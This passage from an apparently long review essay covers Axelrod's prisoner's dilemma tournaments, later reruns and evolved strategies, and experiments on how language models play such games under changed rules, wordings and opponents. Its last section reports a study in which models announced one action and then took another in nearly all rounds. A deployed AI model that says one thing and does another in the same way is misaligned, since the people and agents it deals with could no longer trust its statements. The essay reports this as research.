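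The full table of scores, reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), shows that without the program Downing, a program by Rudy Nydegger would have won with an average of 509 points to tit-for-tat's 498. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.)

Axelrod concluded that many entrants were too competitive for their own good. Joss, for example, was a version of tit-for-tat with a 10% chance of defecting after its opponent cooperated. In a match against tit-for-tat, two of these defections set off so much retaliation that both programs defected in every round after the 25th. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but each program could have scored 600. Axelrod also found that a more forgiving program, tit-for-two-tats, would have won the tournament. It retaliates only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to the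 contestants as a sample program, but nobody entered it.

### The second tournament and Axelrod's advice

Axelrod held a second tournament because he recognised that a program's success depends on its opponents, so a single tournament establishes little. All the entrants received a detailed analysis of the first tournament, including programs that would have won it had they been entered. The second drew 62 entries from six countries, and the random program brought the field to 63. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology.

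Entrants no longer knew how long a match would last. The announced rules gave each match a 0.346% chance of ending after any given round, which makes the median length 200 rounds, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Axelrod actually drew five lengths in advance, between 63 and 308 rounds, and used the same five for every pair.

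Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, but tit-for-two-tats did much worse than it would have done in the first. John Maynard Smith submitted it, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, and it finished outside the top 15, probably because other entrants had read how well a forgiving program would have done in the first tournament and looked for ways to exploit forgiveness.

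Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four traits. It is nice, so it avoids unnecessary conflicts. It retaliates, which discourages opponents from continuing to defect. It forgives, so cooperation can resume after a defection. It is clear, so opponents can work out that cooperating with it benefits them. He also advised players not to try to outscore their opponents and not to be too clever.

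### Running the tournaments again

The code for the first tournament is lost. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on the blog Un peu de math, reports 500 runs of the tournament with programs rebuilt from their published descriptions. Some of the descriptions were vague, so the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals. A program by Bernard Grofman won, and tit-for-tat came eighth. The top eight were the same eight nice programs as in Axelrod's results, so the finding about nice programs held up much better than the identity of the winner.

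The code entered in Axelrod's second tournament survives, and Knight and colleagues got it running again with minimal changes. They couldn't repeat the original run exactly because Axelrod's final tournament code and his random numbers are missing, so they ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat had the highest average score and won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat but has ways of escaping from mutual defection, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile. Axelrod's published result was a single run, and Borufsen's program could have won it with different random numbers.

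Most of the other programs finished within three places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Champion, again named after its author, which dropped from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code that could carry a count over from one match to the next. They fixed it for their reruns but can't tell whether it affected the original result.

### Other formats, scoring rules and payoffs

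Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and determined the winner in a different way. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final, repeating this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat reached the final most often (42% of the time) but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and one that had originally come sixth won 25%.

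The margins behind this result are tiny. Both of these programs beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, exactly the score a program gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Such small differences decide a final between nice programs but hardly matter in a round robin with 15 entrants. When Rapoport and colleagues entered only the eight nice programs, tit-for-tat tied for last place, only four points behind the winner out of about 4,800. The late defections require a known final round, so they would not have worked in the second tournament.

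Counting matches won instead of points changes the order far more. Tit-for-tat comes last with no wins, while a program by Scott Feld rises from 11th place to first with 12 wins. Across the 15 programs, the two rankings are almost uncorrelated (−0.10). Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points. In Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's 2012 tournament of 19 strategies, Extort-2 came second in wins but 18th in points, as Axelrod-Python reports.

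Rapoport and colleagues have less evidence for their argument about payoffs. They cite experiments from the 1960s in which people cooperated between 27% and 77% of the time, depending on the payoffs. They suspect that tit-for-tat might lose if a lone defector gained 200 points and its victim lost 200, while mutual cooperation paid only 1 and mutual defection −1. (By the formula in the previous section, tit-for-tat could then hold off always-defect only if matches averaged about 100 rounds, compared with two under Axelrod's payoffs.) They did not run this tournament, but they cite Kretz's 2011 simulations, in which different payoffs produced different winners.

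### Adding entrants to the original field

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries. They took 209 newer strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library, and added every possible set of one, two, three or four to the original 63. This made almost 79 million tournaments.

| Strategies added | Tit-for-tat wins | Borufsen's program wins |
|---|---|---|
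| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

The new strategies won less than 2% of the tournaments, even when four were added. They mainly changed which of the original programs came first. Knight and colleagues do not explain why tit-for-tat recovers with four additions. These percentages are based on scores averaged over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck, so they are not directly comparable with the 63% from the reruns.

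These results show that tit-for-tat's win did not depend on one or two missing entrants. But four additions make up only 6% of the enlarged field. Most of the other programs were written by people who knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many of these programs imitated it or tried to cooperate with programs like it. The average program in the reruns cooperated in 75% of rounds. When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 programs together, the best of Axelrod's original entrants, Borufsen's, came 16th.

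Noise, a small chance that a program's intended move is flipped, also hurts tit-for-tat. After one accidental defection, two copies of tit-for-tat take turns punishing each other until another accident interrupts them. With 1% noise and only the original 63 entrants, Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is somewhat unfair, since many authors would have prepared for noise if the rules had included it. Some of the old programs coped well anyway. In the field of 272, the best original entrant came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%.

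### Programs trained to win

Of the 15 programs ahead of Borufsen's in the large noise-free field, 11 were trained by machine learning. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes the training. For most of the programs, the researchers started with a population of 40 candidates, scored each against a large collection of opponents, kept the best ten and filled the remaining places with altered versions. They repeated this for 500 generations.

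Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament with 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained programs took the first 11 places by median score. The winner was a lookup table that chooses each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It never finished lower than eighth. With 5% noise, DBS (Desired Belief Strategy), which a human team had designed for noisy games, came first and won three-quarters of the tournaments. Tit-for-tat never won a noise-free tournament, and its median score left it outside the top 15 both with and without noise.

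The trained programs had an advantage because they had been trained against many of their tournament opponents. Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. The results are therefore good evidence that complex programs can beat simple ones when the opponents are familiar, but weaker evidence of how they would do against unfamiliar opponents.

The training rewarded only points, yet the best programs in the noise-free tournament did not defect first. They cooperated with strong opponents, learned to retaliate quickly against weak ones, and gained their extra points by exploiting those weak opponents. Always-defect won about 162 of 175 matches, among the most of any program, but none of the 15 programs with the most points was among the 15 with the most wins.

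### Which traits go with winning

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied the opponent population at random. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 entrants from a pool of 195 strategies. They ran four tournaments with each group, one for each combination of match length (fixed or uncertain) and noise (present or absent), for a total of 45,600 tournaments. Their main analysis covers noise levels and termination probabilities (the chance that a match ends after any given round) of up to 10%.

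The table shows the strategies that came first in each of the four types of tournament, and one that did well in all of them. Strategies are ranked by their median position relative to the number of strategies in the tournament.

| Strategy | Fixed length | Fixed length, noise | Uncertain length | Uncertain length, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved HMM 5 | 1st | 9th | 4th | Outside top 15 |
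| DBS | 13th | 1st | Outside top 15 | Outside top 15 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 2nd | 14th | 1st | Outside top 15 |
| Raider | Outside top 15 | Outside top 15 | Outside top 15 | 1st |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 4th |

Tit-for-tat is outside the top 15 in every column. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy did best everywhere, although a few generalised well. They also suggest that training with noise produces strategies that generalise better. The last program in the table was trained with 5% noise.

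The value of cooperation also depended on the type of tournament. In matches of fixed length without noise, strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher. When the length was uncertain and there was noise, they tended to finish lower, and this relationship was stronger. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore advise being nice when there is no noise or matches are long, retaliating readily in short matches, and being more generous when there is noise. Their revised advice also recommends being a little envious, which means taking some advantage of opponents that allow it, and says players needn't avoid complexity.

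I find the advice on generosity less convincing than the rest because it is based on tournament winners, which often cooperated about half the time after an opponent betrayed them. Across all entrants, though, strategies that cooperated more often after a betrayal tended to rank lower in all four types of tournament, including the noisy ones.

Their last recommendation is to adapt to the field. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. This is only a correlation, and a program can't look up the field's average before it plays. But the correlation may explain why tit-for-tat did so well in the early tournaments. Tit-for-tat copies each opponent's last move, so it cooperates about as often as that opponent does, and therefore about as often as the field as a whole.

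### How much of Axelrod's advice survives

Rapoport and colleagues argue that how to play the game well remains an open question, because tit-for-tat's success depended on one combination of format, scoring rule and payoffs. Knight goes further in a blog post about the 2025 reconstruction, calling it a mistake to generalise from the tournament. He takes tit-for-tat's many wins with added entrants as a sign of how well that field suited it.

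Axelrod acknowledged that a program's success depends on its opponents, and he named programs that would have beaten his winner. His case is stronger for reciprocity in general than for tit-for-tat. Nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues constructed, and the programs that Harper and colleagues trained came to cooperate first and punish defection. Later results support his warning against cleverness least, since complex programs have led the large tournaments since 2017.

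But the evidence for reciprocity comes from tournaments with many programs that will cooperate and many that punish defection. A nice program depends on the cooperators for its points, and the punishers lower the scores of rivals that defect. Cooperative programs did worse with noise and uncertain match lengths, so the advice to be nice applies to a particular kind of environment and population.

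### What fixed programs leave out

Researchers can test so many combinations of entrants because fixed programs carry nothing over from one match to the next. Apart from luck, the score between two programs doesn't depend on which others take part. Knight and colleagues could therefore play each pairing in advance and assemble their 79 million tournaments from the stored results. An evaluator can use the same method to check, with very little extra computation, whether a ranking holds across thousands of different opponent populations.

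The method works only because the rules exclude much of what happens between agents in practice. In the tournaments by Harper and colleagues, programs could not communicate, identify their opponents, watch other matches or remember earlier ones. They therefore could not build reputations, make agreements or change their approach after a bad match. Some programs adjusted to an opponent during a match, but only in ways already written into their code.

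The people who wrote the programs did adapt between Axelrod's two tournaments. They read his analysis, considered how others would use it and wrote new entries. Language models can do this themselves during a competition, so a payoff matrix measured in the early matches may no longer describe the later ones.

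## Experiments that change the rules of the game

A fixed program such as tit-for-tat follows the same strategy whatever the rules are, even when shorter matches reduce what it earns. A language model reads the rules in its prompt and can respond to them. A rule change can therefore affect the model's result by changing both what each strategy earns and which strategy the model chooses. Some researchers have changed the incentives, for example by varying the length of a match. Others have changed details that don't affect incentives, such as the wording of the instructions, so any difference in play must come from the model.

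### Seven tournaments with different match lengths

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven evolutionary tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each tournament repeated a round robin over five phases. Strategies that scored above average gained copies for the next phase, and the others lost copies.

Six of the tournaments had 24 places, filled at the start by two copies each of ten classic programs (including tit-for-tat), a Google model and an OpenAI model. The payoffs were Axelrod's. Before every move, each language model received the rules, the match history and the termination probability, then wrote a short explanation and chose to cooperate or defect. The models made 31,949 decisions in all.

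After each phase, the number of copies of a strategy changed from $N$ to

$$N'=N\left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

where $F$ is the strategy's average score per move and $\bar F$ is the average of that figure across all the strategies still present. Payne and Alloui-Cros rounded the result to a whole number. If the total was then too high, they removed copies of the lowest-scoring strategy, and if it was too low, they added copies of the highest-scoring one.

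With termination probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, matches lasted about ten, four and 1.3 rounds on average. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sixth tournament reintroduced an agent that moves at random in every phase, a step Payne and Alloui-Cros call mutation. The seventh had 20 places, with four copies each of Gemini, OpenAI's model, Claude 3 Haiku, the random agent and a "Bayesian" program that infers its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply.

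| Tournament | Gemini cooperates | OpenAI cooperates | Gemini's final places | OpenAI's final places | Most successful other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 | None (all stay at 2) |
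| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 | Suspicious tit-for-tat (8) |
| Newer models, 10%, mutation | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| Three language models, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 6 | 3 | Bayesian (6) |

At 75%, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew to more than two-thirds of the population. With matches this short, always-defect outscores tit-for-tat in every mixture of the two, so Gemini's response suited the rules. OpenAI's model cooperated even more than in the longer matches and had died out by the third phase.

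The two models' behavior had already diverged between the 10% and 25% conditions. Gemini's chance of cooperating immediately after an opponent exploited it fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, while OpenAI's model's chance rose from 15.5% to 18.5%. OpenAI's model also became more likely to return to cooperation after successfully betraying an opponent, from 33% to 56%, although shorter matches leave less time to benefit from renewed trust.

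Mutation made both models more forgiving. Gemini cooperated after 11.0% of betrayals and OpenAI's model after 23.4%. Gemini finished with one more place than OpenAI's model, whereas it had finished with one fewer in the ordinary 10% run. (The paper's text gives the final count as four to two, but its population table shows three to two.) In the seventh tournament, all three language models cooperated more than 90% of the time. Claude cooperated after 62.6% of betrayals and still finished with five places to the OpenAI model's three. That tournament changed the entrants but kept the 10% termination probability, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the rules.

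Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two language models classify a sample of about 3,200 explanations. About 95% of Gemini's explanations and 76% of those from OpenAI's model referred to the length of the game. In one rare case, Gemini cooperated when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round. It had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning produces the move. The example is consistent with this, but a model already inclined to cooperate might also write down a number that justifies cooperating.

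### How much the population counts can show

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. Each run includes many moves (language models made 1,572 in the 75% run), and a gap between 2.2% and 95.7% is far too large to be luck. The final numbers of copies are much less certain, because one lucky phase changes which opponents everyone meets in the next.

Rounding adds to the problem. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if $2(F/\bar F)^2$ reaches 2.5, which requires a score about 12% above average, and it loses a copy only if its score falls about 13% below average. This helps explain why nothing changed in the newer models' tournament at 25%. Gemini outscored OpenAI's model there, by 2.72 points per move to 2.66, but the difference was too small to change the population.

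In the 10% condition, OpenAI's model gained a third copy and Gemini did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a benefit of cooperation. But the two models averaged 2.80 and 2.79 points per move over the run, so one extra copy is weak evidence of that.

Gemini's victory at 75% also needs some care, because the only other survivor, suspicious tit-for-tat, played almost identically. It defects first and then copies its opponent, so against a model that nearly always defects, it nearly always defects too. The final split of 16 to 8 therefore doesn't measure a difference in skill. The average scores for the whole run, on the other hand, understate Gemini's performance. Its 2.21 is barely above the OpenAI model's 2.17, but it includes the late phases, when nearly everyone defected and a typical move earned one point.

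Only the first phase of each run isolates the effect of the termination probability, because the opponent population may also differ from the second phase on. The cooperation rates in the table pool all five phases.

### Asking for the strategy directly

The models in these tournaments are now several generations old. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models without having them play opponents. They described a situation, such as a previous round in which the model had cooperated and the other agent had defected, and asked each model for its next move 50 times. The prompt called the two options L and R and avoided the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma. A model's answers in five such situations (the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round) give a full strategy for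 a player that remembers one round.

They then varied the termination probability from 1% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change their behaviour. As matches got shorter, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its opponent and after mutual defection. GPT-4o's behaviour varied without a clear trend. Payne and Alloui-Cros had found that one model adapted to match length and another didn't. The same kind of difference appears in this cleaner test, though between different models.

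Changing the payoffs had a wider effect. Pal and colleagues raised the gain for defecting from 0 to 10 points, while mutual cooperation was always worth 10. As the gain rose, GPT-5 moved towards always defecting, and Gemini and GPT-4o became less forgiving. Claude kept the same strategy, defecting only after its opponent had exploited it, until the gain reached 10 and the game stopped being a prisoner's dilemma.

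Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five strategies would score against each other in 15 versions of the game, most of them with different termination probabilities or payoffs, and Claude's strategy came first in 12. The ranking was fairly robust to the rules, at least in a field where almost every strategy cooperates first and keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner. In matches of finite expected length, some opponents can earn more against Claude's strategy than it earns against itself, so a field with more of these opponents could produce a different winner.

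### When the last round is known

Pal and colleagues tested whether models defect in the last round when they know it is the last and can't be punished for it. They had the five models play each other after telling them that the game would last either at least ten rounds or exactly ten. When told at least ten, every model cooperated in every round. When told exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, while the other four models still cooperated throughout. Seeing the gain from defecting in the last round takes only one step of reasoning, so the difficulty of reasoning backwards over ten rounds can't explain why those four didn't defect there.

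In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found more variety among 25 models in games announced to last ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, where people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time, according to the research that Affonso cites. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

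Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not be inclined to reason backward from the last round when making these decisions. A trading partner would see the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus only in the final deal. A test that never announces the end, or that reports one average over all rounds, would largely miss this difference.

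### Agreement in competition, disagreement in cooperation

The last-round results come from a much larger survey, in which Affonso ran the 25 models through 38 standard games, including auctions, bargaining, coordination games and several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and collected 826,990 decisions. The models behaved similarly in competitive games, with an index of competitiveness that ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Success at coordinating ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who used only auctions might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

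The 48-fold gap in cooperation is between two models that faced different sets of opponents, however. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 models that played each other as well as fixed programs, with five trials of each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only fixed programs, with one trial each. The two models' responses to particular moves are easier to compare. After an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%, so their dispositions still differ greatly.

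The comparisons between model generations don't have this problem, because these models all played the same set of matches. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The later models don't fit the pattern in the older tournaments, where OpenAI's models cooperated and Google's exploited.

Affonso's survey shows which kinds of game separate the models, but not which rule causes the difference, because the games differ in several rules at once. An auction, for example, differs from a prisoner's dilemma in its payoffs, its length and the actions available.

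### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the theoretical predictions. Whether tit-for-tat can resist always-defect depends on the ratio $(T-R)/(T-P)$, in which the factor of ten cancels. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this fact to test whether language models respond to the incentives or to the size of the numbers.

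Han and colleagues had each of five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties, multiplied by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The researchers also varied the language (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic) and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. In total, the models played 10,000 matches and made 200,000 decisions. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one.

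| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

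Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one payoff scale and the most cooperative at another, although the game is mathematically the same at both. Its lowest cooperation rate was below every other model's lowest, and its highest was above every other model's highest. The average over all five models varied by only 15 points, because some models' rates rose where others' fell.

The persona results are stranger. When all the penalties were 1 or less, every model cooperated more when told it was selfish. This held at every scale for Qwen and Grok, but the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini when the penalties were larger. The prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, so a suspect who is told to be cooperative might cooperate with the police instead of the other suspect. Han and colleagues' data don't establish this speculative explanation, and it wouldn't account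 for the reversal. They list several possible reasons for the sensitivity to scale, including how models process small decimals and differences in how developers train them, but their design can't separate these.

Within each model, sensitivity to payoff size also differed between languages by a factor of about two, and English produced the largest swings in four of the five models. The comparison between languages is weaker than the one between payoff scales because the instructions differed in more than language. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward.

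Changing the payoffs does not always change how models play. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studied models that received a signal of how similar their opponent was to them. The pattern of cooperation persisted when the experimenters changed the payoffs, and its general shape remained even when they replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes. However, describing opponents by their differences instead of their similarities lowered cooperation. Sensitivity to payoff size may therefore depend on what other information the prompt contains.

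### The same game in different words

The layout of a prompt can affect results as much as the rules do. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and formatted this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two agents with the same layout played ten rounds, those given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

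The layout also changed scores. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest gap possible against that program, since constant defection earns 5 points per round and constant cooperation earns 3. GPT-5.2 therefore defected in practically every round with the table and practically never with the paragraph. A tournament organiser who chose between these layouts for neatness could decide the ranking without noticing.

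Ye and colleagues found much smaller effects when they changed how the prompt displayed the match history. The amount of history may matter more, because *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperation declines when agents can recall more of the past.

Moral wording tends to increase cooperation. Ye and colleagues observed this when the payoffs stayed the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which uses the same game, includes instructions with such wording. The moral version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain, but it also omits the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", which the standard version includes. A difference in results between the two versions could therefore come from the moral language or from the missing name.

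Pal and colleagues added single sentences to an otherwise fixed prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always, and "Be a saint" made four of them always cooperate. These reactions are sensible, since the sentences give the models new goals. But "Maximize your own number of points" also made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, although the prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, but Pal and colleagues' basic prompt has no such instruction, so cooperation rates from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

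Experiments that vary a game's cover story began earlier. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) placed the same games in settings such as international relations, business and sharing between friends, and found that GPT-4 cooperated most in the friendly setting. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that, across three models and four games, the friendly setting raises cooperation by an average of 31 percentage points over a business setting. That estimate uses cooperation rates reconstructed from earlier publications, so it is not an independent confirmation.

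*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample. GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection by its opponent, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round. This behaviour largely persisted with new option labels, different units, two cover stories and longer games. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, but that is relevant information, not just a change of style. Some dispositions are evidently robust, but identifying them requires testing several wordings.

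### Recognising a textbook game

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games in the social sciences, and a model may recall the standard advice instead of working out what to do in its situation. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue against this explanation. They say that random endings and unpredictable opponents make it hard to succeed from memory, and that models presumably trained on the same literature play differently. These are good reasons to think that the models don't replay stored matches, but a model could still retrieve a general lesson, and different models could retrieve different lessons. In the explanation with the miscalculated length, Gemini described tit-for-tat as highly effective in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

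The format of the game also appears to affect behaviour. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models realistic scenarios with the structure of a known game. When the prompt also listed numerical payoffs, the models made the self-interested equilibrium choice 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and in the game of chicken. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, they made that choice in 91% of 490 prisoner's dilemmas. A test in textbook form may therefore overstate how selfishly a model will act when the same conflict arises in ordinary work.

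Disguising a game may not prevent a model from recognizing it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the descriptions of simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Nim to look unfamiliar, while keeping the structure the same. Performance changed little, and the models often named the original game in their reasoning. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models reason about the position instead of recalling it. The result also means that changing the description isn't enough for an evaluator who wants a model to treat a dilemma as new.

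*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) sets out a more demanding test. One variant of the prisoner's dilemma changes the story but keeps the payoffs. Another changes the payoffs so that cooperating is always the better choice. A model that follows the incentives should then cooperate, while one that repeats the usual answer to the dilemma may still defect. A separate question checks whether the model can name the game. Together, these tests can show whether a model is responding to the rules or to its familiarity with the game, which a change of wording alone cannot do.

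### When several rules change together

Changing one rule at a time shows what caused a difference, but the effects of separate changes can't necessarily be added together. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the cooperative persona raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by about 21 points when the penalties were large and lowered it by about 22 when they were small. Someone who tested the persona at only one penalty size would wrongly predict the direction of its effect at the other.

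In real use, several rules usually change at once. A company that moves a purchasing agent from a few long-term suppliers to an open marketplace changes the expected number of future deals, the size of each deal, the messages that agents can exchange and the penalties for breaking a promise. Testing each change separately could miss the combination that causes trouble, but testing every combination of just five rules with three settings each takes 243 environments. Han and colleagues needed 200 conditions per model to cover payoff size, language and persona, all with ten-round matches against a copy of the same model.

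## Experiments that change the opponents

Many of the experiments in the previous section paired a model with a copy of itself. This keeps the opponent the same across conditions, but no model can outperform its own copies, so the scores can't show which model is stronger. Other researchers keep the rules fixed and change who plays. Payne and Alloui-Cros did so in the last of their seven tournaments, which put three language models into one population, but they ran it only once. Larger experiments have since tested the same models with copies, rivals and teammates. New opponents can change a model's score even if it plays as before, but they can also change how it plays, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

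### Poker among copies and among rivals

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two hidden cards and may bet any or all of its chips. Each player started with 1,000 chips. The same model filled all six seats in self-play, while six different models played each other in mixed play. Both settings used the same rules and prompt, and each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands in each.

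| Model | Hands won, self-play | Hands won, mixed play | Net chips per won hand, self-play | Net chips per won hand, mixed play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 30.8% | 413 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 19.2% | 205 | 168 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 18.7% | 165 | 147 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.9% | 12.9% | 62 | 125 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0% | 12.1% | 25 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 8.1% | 28 | 163 |

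The win rates in self-play are all about 17% because six identical players each expect to win one hand in six, however well they play. Profit in self-play doesn't show which model is better either, because whatever one copy wins, the other copies lose.

Self-play does show how each model plays. Gemini entered only about a fifth of its hands voluntarily and won 81% of those, mostly for small pots. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and won 40% of them, but its average gain on a winning hand was nearly 15 times Gemini's. The two models won about equally often in self-play, but when all six models shared a table, GPT-5.4 won almost four times as many hands as Gemini.

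The player who wins the most hands may not make the most money, because a few big losses can outweigh many small wins. Rong and colleagues report how often each model won and its average net gain on the hands it won, but neither figure subtracts what it lost on other hands. Multiplying the two gives winnings, before losses, of roughly 4,000 chips per 100 hands for GPT-5.4 and 3,200 for Claude, a much smaller lead than GPT-5.4 had in win rate. By the same figures, GPT-5.4 entered and lost about 23 hands in every 100, compared with about 15 for Claude, so Claude could have finished with more chips. Rong and colleagues did not use the outcomes to rank the models by skill. They have published the full logs, so anyone could calculate the profits.

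Rong and colleagues were mainly interested in style, which they measured by how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before the first shared cards appeared. Neither measure changed significantly between the two settings for Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen or MiMo. Among rivals, GPT-5.4, already the most aggressive model, entered and raised more often, while Gemini, already the most cautious, did both less often. They call this a form of social polarisation.

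A simpler explanation is that all six models kept their own strategies, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini faced different situations in mixed play. The prompt described only the current hand and didn't identify the other models, so no model could learn during a session that its opponents were cautious. In self-play, GPT-5.4 sat among five aggressive players and Gemini among five cautious ones. In mixed play, GPT-5.4 would more often find that the players before it had folded, and Gemini would more often find that someone had raised. With unchanged strategies, GPT-5.4 would then enter more hands and Gemini fewer, which is what happened. The averages can't show whether the two models' strategies really changed, but comparing their decisions in matching situations in the logs might.

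### Promises that other models read differently

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its action, with no penalty for choosing a different one from the one it had announced. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. Some groups used only one model, and others included one or two agents running a second model.

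In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive meal. When all the players were copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 ordered a different meal from the one it had announced 96.7% of the time, and Llama did so 98.4% of the time. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2.00 points per round. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and each earned 2.99, almost exactly what a fully cooperative group gets. Llama's false announcements did no harm in a group where everyone behaved the same way.

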